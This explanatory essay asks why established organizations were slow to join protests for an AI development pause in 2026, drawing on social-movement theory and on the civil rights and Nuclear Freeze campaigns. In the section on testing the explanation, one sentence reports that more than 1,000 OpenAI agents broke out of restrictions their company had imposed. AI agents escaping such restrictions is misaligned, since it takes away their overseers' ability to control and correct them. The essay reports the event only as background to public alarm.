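# Why established organizations have been slow to join protest for a pause in AI development

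## Why protest movements have relied on existing organizations

A pause in AI development, which some campaigners call a freeze, would halt the building of more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) until companies or governments meet stated conditions. The demand reached a wide public in 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and industry figures, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter. They asked AI laboratories to stop for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Groups that formed around the demand have since held marches that drew hundreds of people.

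Far more people than that tell pollsters they are worried about AI. In a 2026 survey by the Associated Press, its polling partner NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, 53% of Americans were "extremely" or "very" concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People can worry about their electricity bills without having an opinion about AI escaping human control. But a march needs very few of the people who are worried, since one in ten thousand American adults would make a crowd of more than 25,000.

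One explanation for the gap is that, for most of the campaign's short history, no established organization was bringing its members to protests. An established organization here means one, such as a church, union or student association, that had its own members, money and meetings before it took up the cause. The lack of organizational support began to change in autumn 2026, when unions and national advocacy groups backed a walkout in October and the president of the American Federation of Teachers called for a frontier pause on 1 December. Sociologists developed this kind of explanation in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely through debates about the American civil rights movement.

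### What the campaigners demand

The mildest version of a pause leaves the decision to the companies. Meta has said that it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems outran their ability to operate them safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed these promises in September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to honor them. On 30 November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry slowdown in an essay but rejected the pause that marchers want, describing stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest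 AI model over safety concerns*.

Executives who sound more open to a pause usually say that everyone else must stop too. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. A treaty is the obvious way to meet that condition. Sanders has compared such a treaty to the nuclear agreement that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

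A superintelligence ban goes further than either, because it would permanently forbid AI that exceeds human abilities across the board, whatever safeguards its makers offered. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines such a ban with a temporary pause, is the clearest legislative form the demand has taken. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

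The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the House bill, which covers systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (integer or floating-point). A new secretary for AI would adjust this threshold every year. Until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions would face up to 20 years in prison. Once the department was running, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, and they could not build systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that these include the capacity to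 deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify their own functions.

The definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill as introduced covers AI that surpasses human performance. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity. The change matters to an organization deciding whether to endorse the bill, because a ban on AI that matches humans would cover a good deal more than a ban on AI that surpasses them.

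In September the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, called for a pause and a superintelligence ban to top her party's agenda (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027 (Common Dreams, 2026). President Trump still opposes any such measure.

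Sanders has also proposed, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a moratorium on data centers. It would stop new construction but would not itself stop anyone from training a model in existing data centers. Several data-center questions were on local ballots on 3 November, and most voters opposed the projects, though Tom's Hardware notes that utility costs and noise drive much of that opposition. Opponents of a data center tend to live near one another and face the same electricity costs, whereas people who fear superintelligence may have only that fear in common.

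### Why worry alone does not fill a street

Until the 1970s, most American sociologists thought people protested because they suffered and came to share a belief about the cause. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted that the link was so close, citing several studies that had found little or no relation between how deprived people were, or felt, and whether they took part in collective action. They proposed to assume instead that there is "always enough discontent in any society" to supply a movement's rank and file, provided that someone organizes it effectively and brings resources. Their example was the campaign for Medicare. Older Americans needed money for medical care, but the groups that lobbied for the program did not grow directly out of that need. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the national union federation, organized older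 people into these groups after the legislation was already before Congress.

The economist Mancur Olson described the underlying problem in 1965. Movements seek collective goods, which reach everyone whether or not they helped. If a pause made the world safer, it would do so for people who stayed at home too. A marcher is certain to pay a train fare and lose a Saturday, but her presence changes the chance of success by an amount too small to notice, and that amount shrinks as the crowd grows. She can be very frightened of AI and still have no selfish reason to go. McCarthy and Zald therefore tried to explain how anyone overcomes this problem, and they looked to incentives and to structures that reduce the time and money needed to take part.

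"Resource Mobilization and Social Movements" (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) defines a social movement as a set of opinions and beliefs in a population that favor some change in society, and a social movement organization as a formal body that adopts those goals and tries to achieve them. By this definition, a large movement, such as one for an AI pause, can exist without anyone protesting. McCarthy and Zald judge whether opinion will become action by how far the people who share it are already organized, through communities or associations. Social scientists later adopted the term "mobilizing structures" for the organizations, networks and meeting places through which people enter collective action.

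McCarthy and Zald's heavy emphasis on money, professional staff and sympathetic outsiders is the weakest part of their account. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizations, External Resources, and Professionalization*, an annotated reading list for a sociology course, describes some of their hypotheses as "clearly wrong" and others as quite useful. The list also includes Marshall Ganz's study of California farm labor between 1959 and 1966, which suggests that resources alone don't determine success. The insurgent United Farm Workers succeeded while a better-funded rival union failed, and Ganz credited leaders who knew more, were more motivated and chose better strategy.

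In *Social Conflict and Social Movements* (1973), Anthony Oberschall argued that movements grow by bloc recruitment, in which an existing group joins together through its own leaders and ties, rather than by collecting isolated individuals one at a time. A canvasser who wants a hundred marchers from the general public must persuade a hundred strangers. If she instead persuades one pastor, and a fifth of his 500-member congregation follows him, she gets a hundred marchers from one conversation. Oberschall thought mobilization depended most on how closely a population's members were tied to one another and how far the population stood apart from the people in power. A closely tied and excluded population could mobilize fast, while one with few internal ties might produce short outbursts but would struggle to sustain protest.

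People who worry about frontier AI seem to be loosely tied to one another. The closest parallel in this literature is the American abortion dispute, which McCarthy analyzed in a paper from the early 1980s. Opponents of abortion had relatively little money, but they had church ties and could call on volunteers. Supporters of abortion rights had no comparable ties, so their organizations depended on donations from people scattered across the country. McCarthy called this an infrastructure deficit. A cause with this deficit can pay for lobbyists and advertisements but still struggle to draw a large crowd.

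Doug McAdam took the argument further in *Political Process and the Development of Black Insurgency* (1982). His political process model has three parts. Political conditions must shift so that a challenge looks less hopeless, the aggrieved population must have its own organizations, and its members must come to see their situation as both unjust and changeable, which McAdam called cognitive liberation. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society contrasts this model with the version in which elite sponsors outside the population supply the money and leadership. McAdam challenged the sponsor version by comparing the number of reports of black protest in the *New York Times* index with the money that outside donors gave to civil rights organizations. The money rose after the protest did, so it could hardly have started it. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert later extended his data and found that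 elite money had gone mostly to moderate groups.

McAdam's model also explains why organizations may stay out of protest for years. American unions and churches existed in both 2023 and 2026. If he is right, their existence was not enough to produce protest, which also depended on whether their members thought a pause was possible and whether anyone in power was listening.

In 1980, David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson reported that about four in five American members of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, had joined through someone they already knew. They also reviewed published studies of other movements, and personal ties were the main route into almost all of them. The exception was Hare Krishna, which demanded that members give up most outside relationships and so had to recruit strangers in public places. The researchers concluded that people are more likely to join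 if they know a member and have no other ties that hold them back. Much of this evidence comes from religious groups. It also describes people who joined, so it is harder to tell how many friends of members were invited and declined.

### What an organization brings with it

Put together, these works suggest a fairly definite list of things that an existing organization has and a new campaign lacks.

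One reason protest movements have relied on existing organizations is that members of an organization already trust one another. Most people do not want to attend a very small protest. Someone who trusts thirty people from her choir to show up is more likely to go herself, which makes them more likely to go too. Trust also helps when the subject is unfamiliar. Few people can judge for themselves whether a given AI system is dangerous, so most will believe a colleague more readily than a stranger.

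Leaders of existing organizations save a campaign most of the work of persuasion because they bring in their members as a group, as in Oberschall's account of bloc recruitment. They also know how to run a meeting, deal with the police and speak to a reporter, which a new group has to learn in public. But a leader who says no closes off the whole membership at once.

An organization that meets every week already has a room and an audience, so nobody has to give up an extra evening to hear about AI. The organizer can raise the subject in March, answer questions in April and ask people to sign up in May, whereas a street canvasser gets one attempt. Dues or collections pay for coaches, printing and staff time, so members who join a protest give up only an afternoon and don't have to pay a fare or plan the trip. This money also doesn't depend on pleasing a donor.

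Organizations can tell their members the date and place of a protest through newsletters, phone lists and announcements at meetings. Any campaign with a large e-mail list can also do this, and can mobilize people who already agree. But an organization's members hear about the protest from someone they know, who will notice whether they respond.

Existing organizations address Olson's free-rider problem most directly by giving members a personal reason to attend. McAdam wrote about solidary incentives, which are the friendship, standing and sense of honor that people get from belonging to a group. A new campaign can't offer these at first, but a congregation or union local has built them over decades. Once its members treat a protest as part of belonging, anyone who skips it has to explain her absence to the others, so she has a reason to go whether or not her presence changes the outcome.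 She could still benefit from the protest's success without attending, but she would risk her standing in the group.

Members do not automatically turn out to protest when their national office signs a statement. In a 1989 study of the John Birch Society, Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman argued that organizations mobilize money nationally and action locally, and that it is difficult to be strong at both levels. People who pay dues to a national body may have no interest in doing anything where they live. A public endorsement therefore tells us little about turnout until somebody asks the members to act.

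### The argument that organization dampens protest

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward published *Poor People's Movements* in 1977, the same year as McCarthy and Zald's paper, and came close to the opposite conclusion. They studied four American movements: those of the unemployed and of industrial workers in the 1930s, the civil rights movement, and the welfare rights movement of the 1960s. They argued that poor people win concessions by disruption, such as striking, sitting in, refusing rent or crowding welfare offices, because officials give ground to restore order. In their view, organizers then make the seemingly sensible mistake of using the unrest to enroll members, elect officers and hold conventions. Officials find the new organization easier to deal with than a crowd, so they offer it meetings and sometimes money, and its leaders begin to restrain their members to keep that access.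 When the unrest fades, officials lose interest, and the organization can neither cause disruption nor influence them.

The claim plausibly applies to the pause campaign. A large advocacy group with staff in Washington has reasons to prefer amending bills to marching. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" but declined to endorse their ban, saying that a "more measured approach" was necessary. He may be right on the merits, but an organization that takes part in the policy debate is exposed to the pressure that Piven and Cloward described.

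Jenkins (1983), reviewing the field, agreed with them that disruption brings success and that people can mount it without formal organization. He thought them wrong to say that formal organization is necessarily incompatible with mobilization. One movement that stayed militant while keeping a formal organization is enough to refute that claim, but not the weaker claim that organizations often calm protest down.

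The two camps also conflict less than their titles suggest. Piven and Cloward mainly criticized the formal mass-membership organizations that organizers build during an upheaval, whereas the churches and workplaces in Oberschall's and McAdam's accounts already existed. Piven and Cloward also insisted that daily institutional life determines who can protest and how. Factory workers, for example, can strike because a factory gathers them in one place and needs their labor. By that logic, the people best placed to disrupt frontier AI may be those who build it. Several current employees of AI companies signed on in support of the Sanders–Casar bill, including a researcher on safety systems at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Signing is far less disruptive than striking, but Piven and Cloward would probably have watched those employees more closely than the churches.

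### How to test the explanation on AI

Scholars of this school mostly studied movements that had become large, and nearly all large movements had organizations behind them. Their cases are therefore of little help in estimating how often an organized population had a grievance and did not protest. The most informative cases are those where organizations were present but turnout stayed low, or where turnout was high without them.

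The explanation can be tested on the pause campaign. If it is right, most people at the larger protests should have come with others from an organization they already belonged to, and should say they heard about the protest from a person rather than a post or an article. Turnout should jump when an organization starts asking its members to come, especially where local leaders do the asking, and should exceed what the pause groups can produce from their own lists. The best test would compare turnout from branches of one organization in the same region and the same week, where some branches recruited for a march and others did not.

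Several findings would count against the view that protest depends on existing organizations. If a union or church with many thousands of members endorses a pause, asks them to march and gets a few dozen, then the lack of an organization was not the main obstacle. If a very large crowd gathers through social media alone, existing organizations cannot be a requirement, although they might still determine whether the crowd comes back. The view would also be weaker if organizations joined only after their members had changed their minds and begun to act, because the protest would then have started without them.

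The most serious rival explanation is that worried people may not want a pause. They may want cheaper electricity, protection for their jobs or stricter testing, or they may accept Trump's view that slowing down hands the lead to China. Casar has said that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. If members reject a pause after a trusted leader has asked them to support it, the demand itself is the obstacle. Most of the evidence from 2023 to mid-2026 can't show whether this is the case, because hardly any leaders had asked their members, so the organizational explanation remains possible.

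The events of late 2026 are more informative, but their effects are hard to separate. In July more than 1,000 OpenAI agents broke out of the restrictions the company had placed on them. The Sanders–Casar bill followed in September, the walkout in October and the election in November. Organizational involvement and public alarm grew together, so a larger crowd in October is not enough to establish which of them drew people.

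## Black churches, colleges and the NAACP in the civil rights movement

In *The Origins of the Civil Rights Movement* (1984), the sociologist Aldon Morris traced the protests of the 1950s and early 1960s to existing black churches, colleges and local associations. Researchers who later counted the cities, ministers and students that stayed out of the protests found a narrower role for organizations than Morris had.

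### The Montgomery bus boycott

Police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks on 1 December 1955 for refusing to give her bus seat to a white passenger. Parks was secretary of the local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which had long fought segregation in the courts. E. D. Nixon, a founder of the branch and a leader of the black union of sleeping-car porters, had spent almost a year urging people to boycott the buses, according to American Heritage's *Rosa Parks Wouldn't Budge*. The Women's Political Council, led by Jo Ann Robinson, an English professor at Alabama State College, called a one-day boycott for Monday 5 December.

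The ministers joined after that. Robinson, in *The Montgomery Bus Boycott and the Women Who Started It*, recalled leaving leaflets at a church where many of the city's black clergymen were meeting on the Friday. One of them asked around and learned that the congregations already planned to stay off the buses "with or without their ministers' leadership". The ministers then decided to lead, and Robinson thought they might have lost members if they had refused. She was describing her own campaign, so she may have overrated its reach, but she also gave the ministers much of the credit for the boycott's success. If she was right, Montgomery's churchgoers decided to join before their pastors did, so the pastors did not bring them in as a bloc.

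The churches mainly gave practical help. More than 100 leaders met that evening at Dexter Avenue Baptist Church and set up a transport committee, which worked all night lining up cars and taxis and mapping pickup routes along the bus lines. The group planned a mass meeting for Monday at Holt Street Baptist Church, the roomiest black church in the city. The local press helped unintentionally. A domestic worker had given a leaflet to her white employer, and the resulting news stories reached black residents whom the leaflets had missed. On Monday one bus driver took in only $6.30 in six hours.

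That afternoon 18 people met at another church and elected Martin Luther King Jr. chairman of the new Montgomery Improvement Association, according to the minutes in Macmillan's *Montgomery Improvement Association, Meeting Minutes, 1956*. They chose King, the 26-year-old pastor of Dexter Avenue, partly because he was new in town and most white residents had never heard of him, so he would not alarm them (Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Montgomery Improvement Association*). Robinson estimated that 6,000 people gathered at Holt Street that night, spread over three blocks.

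According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, the association held mass meetings twice a week for the first few months, in one church after another, with songs and Scripture readings. Organizers collected donations at these meetings, and volunteers ran the car pools. The boycott lasted 381 days and ended with a Supreme Court ruling against bus segregation, after the association worked with the NAACP on a legal challenge. Montgomery is therefore stronger evidence that churches can sustain a protest for a year than that the protest would have won without lawyers.

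### Ministers, branches and training schools

Activist ministers then formed the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), led by King. Unlike the NAACP, it had no individual members. Churches and local groups affiliated with it, usually through their ministers, and paid for their own activities, while the central office raised money nationally, mostly from northern black churches. Morris called communities with activist churches and protest organizations "local movement centers", a term that Beyerlein and Andrews (2011) also use. Oliver (2014), in her teaching notes on Morris's book, notes that the umbrella organizations in Montgomery, Tallahassee and Birmingham united groups that had previously competed, and that a relative newcomer led each one. These newcomers had probably not yet taken sides in old quarrels.

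The network did not produce mass protest for several years. SCLC's first large campaign, a voter registration drive called the Crusade for Citizenship, floundered. Ella Baker, who oversaw it, feared in 1958 that "we are losing the initiative". She had clashed with the ministers over whether a central leader or groups should hold authority, and they were slow to adopt her proposal for adult citizenship classes.

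The NAACP had far more members than any other civil rights organization. Its branches enrolled about 1.5% of black people in southern cities, and its lawyers had won the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. That victory made it a target, and Alabama outlawed it. Members elsewhere risked their jobs, and Oliver's notes mention a teacher who was fired for saying he belonged. The national office was also wary of confrontation, which Morris considers typical of bureaucratic organizations. In Montgomery the NAACP contributed lawyers and experienced people, and the churches provided the crowds.

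Morris called organizations "movement halfway houses" if they had skills, contacts and a memory of earlier struggles but no mass following. The best known was the Highlander Folk School, which many future protest leaders attended. Myles Horton ran it on the principle that oppressed people could work out answers to their own problems, so teachers asked questions and kept groups talking. Septima Clark developed the citizenship schools on the same lines. As they spread across the South, Highlander handed them to SCLC because it did not want to run such a large program. The Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist group, began teaching King and his colleagues nonviolent methods only after the bus boycott was under way. It also published a comic book about Montgomery, which reached one of the students who later sat in at Greensboro. Halfway houses could train a few people well, but they depended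 on churches and colleges to supply the rest of the movement's participants.

### How the sit-ins spread

On 1 February 1960 four freshmen from North Carolina Agricultural and Technical College sat down at the Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. More students came on each of the following days, and within about a week students were sitting in elsewhere in the state. By 14 April there had been sit-ins in 66 southern cities. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a northern group with a small membership, had used the tactic in Chicago in 1943. An NAACP youth council in Oklahoma City had begun sit-ins in 1958 that eventually opened several lunch counters to Black customers, but neither effort had led to sit-ins across the South.

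Morris (1981) argued that the 1960 wave of sit-ins came out of existing institutions and that activists organized most sit-ins in churches tied to SCLC, with campuses playing a lesser part. Lewis Killian and Anthony Oberschall replied that he had exaggerated the role of established leaders, and thought students had copied one another. Andrews and Biggs, in *The Dynamics of Protest Diffusion* (2006), pointed out that both sides had studied only cities with sit-ins, and mostly a few large ones. Witnesses also had reasons to mislead, since protesters in 1960 played down outside help so that opponents could not blame "outside agitators", and leaders later stood to gain by exaggerating their own part.

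Andrews and Biggs therefore took all 334 southern cities with at least 10,000 inhabitants and 1,000 black residents. They followed each one from 1 February to 14 April, leaving out Sundays, and dropped it from the count after its first sit-in. This gave 18,990 city-days, to which they fitted the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bW + Σ cₖXₖ + Σ dₘDₘ

Here p is the chance that a city with no sit-in yet has its first one on a given day. W marks Thursdays, Fridays and Saturdays, when sit-ins were more frequent. The X terms describe the city, for example its number of black college students, and the D terms count sit-ins elsewhere, some of them giving more weight to nearby cities. Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which a one-unit increase in that term multiplies the odds of a first sit-in when the other terms stay the same. The p-value is the probability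 of finding an effect at least that large by chance if there were no real effect.

| Trait or event | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CORE chapter (12 cities) | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| NAACP college chapter (15 cities) | 2.14 | 0.04 |
| SCLC affiliate or board member (34 cities) | 1.94 | 0.07 |
| NAACP youth council (125 cities) | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| NAACP branch members (square root of the number) | 0.985 | 0.18 |
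| Sit-in in the past three days in a city whose newspaper circulated locally | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Sit-in in the past three days in a city whose college shared an athletic association | 1.23 | 0.30 |

The size of the NAACP's membership made no detectable difference to whether a city had a sit-in. The NAACP had branches in 206 of the cities, so at least 140 cities had a branch and no sit-in. CORE's income in 1959 was 7% of the NAACP's, yet a CORE chapter almost tripled the odds of a sit-in. Andrews and Biggs concluded that a cadre of committed activists mattered and mass membership did not. The CORE chapter that began the Tallahassee sit-ins had 18 dues-paying members. In Nashville, the minister James Lawson had been training a handful of students in nonviolence since the previous autumn. John Lewis, one of those students, recalled that 90 to 95% of the people who came to the church in the week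 before the first sit-in had no such training.

Sit-ins took place in 24 of SCLC's 34 cities, or about 70%, compared with about 14% of the other 300. This gap offers less support for Morris than it first appears, because SCLC cities tended to have larger black populations and more students. Once Andrews and Biggs allowed for such differences, the effect shrank to roughly a doubling, which might be due to chance. In New Orleans, a member of SCLC's board led the city's alliance of black ministers, but students at Dillard University backed off under threat of expulsion. Six other cities had sit-ins without any movement organization.

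The number of black college students in a city was the best predictor of a first sit-in. In an otherwise typical city, the estimated chance of one on a given day late in the week was 0.22%. A CORE chapter raised that chance to 0.64%, and having 425 black students instead of 16 raised it to 1.97%.

News reports spread the idea of sit-ins from city to city. Lonnie King, a student in Atlanta, read about the Greensboro sit-in in a black newspaper and took the article to his fellow student Julian Bond, and the two went on to lead the sit-ins there. Most papers opposed the tactic in their editorials, but students learned from the news pages how many cities had joined. Andrews and Biggs found no sign that friendships between cities also spread the sit-ins. Their statistical measure of friendship was crude, since it was based only on whether colleges played each other at sport, but they also searched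 interviews and contemporary accounts and found no protester who had learned of a sit-in from an acquaintance elsewhere. Friends did recruit one another within a campus or a city.

Organizations became more important once a sit-in had begun. CORE and the NAACP sent staff to North Carolina within two weeks and supplied training, lawyers and money. Baker encouraged the student protesters to hold a conference in April, which led to the founding of the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. According to Oliver's notes, Morris considered Baker's telephone calls to colleges after Greensboro important, but Baker remembered little or no communication between students at sit-ins in different states.

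These results don't settle how far the wave depended on established organizations, because activists had created CORE, SCLC and the NAACP to fight segregation. The colleges existed for another purpose, and the wave spread where they had students. A defender of Morris can say that campuses, like churches, put people with a shared grievance in daily contact. But the colleges brought the protesters together unintentionally. They did not adopt the cause as institutions, and many administrators tried to stop the protests.

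### Most churches stayed out

For much of the twentieth century, before black churches became known as the heart of the movement, critics more often accused them of failing the struggle for freedom, according to an essay in Religion & Politics. *Who Joined the Sit-ins and Why* (Biggs 2006) gathers similar evidence from the movement's height. The Birmingham minister Fred Shuttlesworth and his congregation became famous for their protests, but J. L. Ware, who presided over an association representing 200 of the city's Baptist churches, thought Shuttlesworth's organization "too militant for its own good". During the 1963 Birmingham campaign, SCLC's executive director estimated that about one minister in ten supported it. Historians of Mississippi have reached similar conclusions about churches there.

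Gary Marx's *Religion* (1967) examined whether religion made individuals more or less militant, using a national survey of black adults in metropolitan areas. Respondents answered seven questions about civil rights, including whether they would join a demonstration, and Marx counted anyone who gave the militant answer to at least five as militant. Leaving out members of small sects, who were the least militant, he found that 26% of the very religious were militant, compared with 30% of the somewhat religious, 45% of the not very religious and 70% of the not at all religious. The last group had only 36 people, but the pattern mostly held when he compared people of similar age, education, region and sex.

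Marx also found that among very religious people, 39% of those who cared mainly about life on earth were militant, compared with 15% of those more concerned with the afterlife. A Detroit housewife told interviewers that she did not "go for demonstrations" because God would give everyone his portion at the appointed time. Two-thirds of the militants were still very or somewhat religious, since most people in the sample were. *Religiosity and Black Militancy* repeated the comparison with a 1969 sample and found a weaker link, which had reversed among younger people, women and non-Baptists.

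Marx measured attitudes, and people can hold militant opinions without protesting. Biggs studied participation by reanalyzing a 1962 survey of students at black colleges in the South, about a quarter of whom had taken part in the sit-ins. He estimated the probability that a typical student already enrolled in spring 1960 had protested. It was 45% for a Baptist who went to church often and 73% for a student who seldom went. But the probability was higher in a city with an SCLC presence (45%) than in one without (24%). Both findings can be true if a few activist churches drew in students from the whole city while most congregations did not encourage their members to protest. Biggs suggested that frequent churchgoers had less time or disliked confrontation. Living in a dormitory made no significant difference, which weakens the idea that campus ties alone explain who joined.

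### Why some organizations could act

Black congregations paid their own ministers, so white employers could not stop a pastor's wages as they could a maid's or a teacher's. Students had no jobs to lose. Oliver connects the firings of NAACP members with the prominence of students and self-employed professionals in the movement. It fits this explanation that sit-ins were less likely in cities where more black men were unemployed or did unskilled work. Similarly, Biggs found that students at state-controlled colleges, where administrators had reason to fear for their funding, protested less. Louisiana's Southern University expelled 16 students in May 1960.

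Financial independence does not explain why some ministers joined the protests and most did not. The nine in ten who stayed out of the Birmingham campaign mostly lived on church collections too, and a secure salary did not protect them from church bombings. The difference probably had several other causes. Some ministers preached that God wanted justice in this world, while others told their members to wait. A newcomer such as King had less standing to lose than the head of a 200-church association. Montgomery's ministers were also under pressure from members who had already decided to act, and many pastors elsewhere may not have been.

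Church members also had unusually little to disagree about in the grievance itself. Segregation applied to all of them, and by confining black doctors and maids to the same neighborhoods, it also put them in the same congregations. Black riders made up at least 70% of the Montgomery bus company's passengers. Members were unlikely to tell a minister who took up the boycott that it was someone else's problem, although they might well have told him that it was dangerous or ungodly.

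The tactics also suited the organizations. In a bus boycott, members stopped paying fares, and their churches could help them keep going with cars, collections and meeting rooms. A few brave students could hold a sit-in at a nearby lunch counter without waiting for a national office to approve it. Success still depended on the target. Protesters in Albany, Georgia, filled the jails in 1961 and 1962 and won no concessions, whereas the planners of the Birmingham campaign aimed at the income of downtown stores. Members of a church that supports a pause in AI development have no equally direct way to apply pressure, because staying at home would not stop a company from training a model.

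## The Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s

Americans who feared nuclear war around 1980 had the same difficulty, because they could not boycott missiles the way a congregation could boycott a bus company. They turned instead to votes in town meetings, on ballot measures, and within churches, unions and professional associations. The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which grew out of this work, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It is the closest historical parallel to the campaign for an AI pause. An expert wrote the demand, most people could not judge the danger for themselves, and existing organizations spread the idea across the country in about two years.

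### Forsberg's call and the groups behind it

Randall Forsberg, a defense and disarmament researcher, had been giving talks to peace groups since 1975 and thought they needed an achievable common goal. In December 1979 she spoke to the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear organization. Its main backers were the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker body; Clergy and Laity Concerned; and the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation. The historian Lawrence Wittner notes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that these groups were already promoting an American moratorium on making and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg told the meeting that if they asked both superpowers to stop, "the great majority of the American people" would agree with them.

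She began drafting the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" later that month. It argued that the two countries' arsenals were roughly equal, so a freeze would favor neither and would open the way to deep cuts. The three groups and Forsberg's institute published the Call in April 1980. Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa also wrote a plan for the years to 1984. The campaign would win over peace organizations first, then major interest groups, then the wider public, before taking the issue into elections.

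Even the peace groups needed some persuading. AFSC's New England staff debated at length whether to support a proposal that would neither abolish nuclear weapons nor end the danger of war. They decided to support it as an important first step, one of the organizers recalled in an account for AFSC.

### The first votes, in western Massachusetts

The first public vote on a freeze came about four years ahead of the plan. Randy Kehler, a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, worked at a community peace center in western Massachusetts. In a 1987 WGBH interview, *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, he recalled first hearing the idea in fall 1979, during the Senate debate over SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty to limit long-range weapons. Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, had proposed an amendment calling for a mutual halt. Kehler understood that Hatfield got the idea from advisers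 in Sojourners, a Christian community in Washington whose members the senator met at prayer breakfasts. They had been talking to Forsberg and other peace activists.

Massachusetts voters can put advisory questions on the ballot by collecting signatures. Kehler's group started in January 1980 with Frances Crowe of AFSC's local office, and he had already worked on ballot campaigns against nuclear power plants. Wittner writes that the movement's leaders were dismayed, because a defeat would have hurt them before they had properly begun. In November the question passed in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military buildup, won the presidency on the same day. By Kehler's account, Reagan also narrowly carried the area, while the freeze won by about two to one.

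Kehler valued the ballot question mostly because it gave canvassers a reason to knock on doors. Householders who heard that they would be voting on something in November usually asked what it was. Kehler telephoned newsrooms until three in the morning, but only *The Nation* and a few peace and religious journals reported the result. Activists elsewhere still heard about it and copied the method.

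The campaign held its first national conference in March 1981 and chose Kehler as coordinator. Its founders wanted to look mainstream, so they turned down office space from East Coast peace groups and put the headquarters in St. Louis. The first year's budget was about $40,000, most of it from a few wealthy people. Once the press took notice in 1982, donors and foundations called Kehler to ask where to send a check. The large sums arrived after the movement had begun to grow, much as McAdam found in the civil rights movement.

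### Vermont's town meetings

David McCauley, AFSC's coordinator in Vermont, took the Massachusetts method to the town meetings where Vermonters settle local business every March. He promised his regional committee that 15 towns would back the freeze in 1981 and 175 in 1982. Volunteers collected the signatures needed to put it on each town's agenda and publicized it with a walk from Washington, Vermont, to Moscow, Vermont. In 1981, 17 towns voted on the freeze, and all of them passed it.

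Counts of the Vermont towns that voted for the freeze in March 1982 differ. The Burlington Free Press (1982) reported 129 the next morning. Wittner gives 159 out of 180, and The Commons' *How Vermont ended the Cold War and other lessons in grassroots power* reports that 192 towns considered the question and all but 32 passed it. The AFSC organizer claims 177. About 160 is the most likely figure, since two separate counts agree on it. Support varied by town. Pittsfield voted 43 to 2 in favor and Colchester 1,195 to 638, but Franklin rejected the freeze by 113 to 11.

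AFSC's state coordinators led most of this work across New England, where 330 town meetings eventually backed the freeze. This is the campaign's best example of an established organization winning votes as well as issuing a statement. But few of the voters can have been AFSC members. They had come to meetings that would have taken place anyway, and the organizers got the freeze onto the agenda.

Reporters described the result as a sudden outburst of public concern. Later that month Senators Edward Kennedy and Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in Congress, and local groups multiplied so fast that Kehler's office could not keep a current list of them. By mid-1982 the campaign was established in three-quarters of the country's congressional districts.

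### Churches, professional associations and unions

Wittner lists nearly every major American religious body among the endorsers, including the National Council of Churches, the Roman Catholic Church, the Methodists, the Lutherans and the Synagogue Council of America, but not the fundamentalist denominations. In May 1983 the Catholic bishops issued *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter (a formal statement of teaching to the church's members), which Kehler counted as an endorsement of the freeze. The sociologist David Meyer observes in *How to Save the World* that once nuclear weapons became a matter of public debate, the clergy brought the methods they already used, from sermons to civil disobedience. Even after a denomination issued a statement, each pastor decided whether to raise the matter on Sunday, and how many did is unknown.

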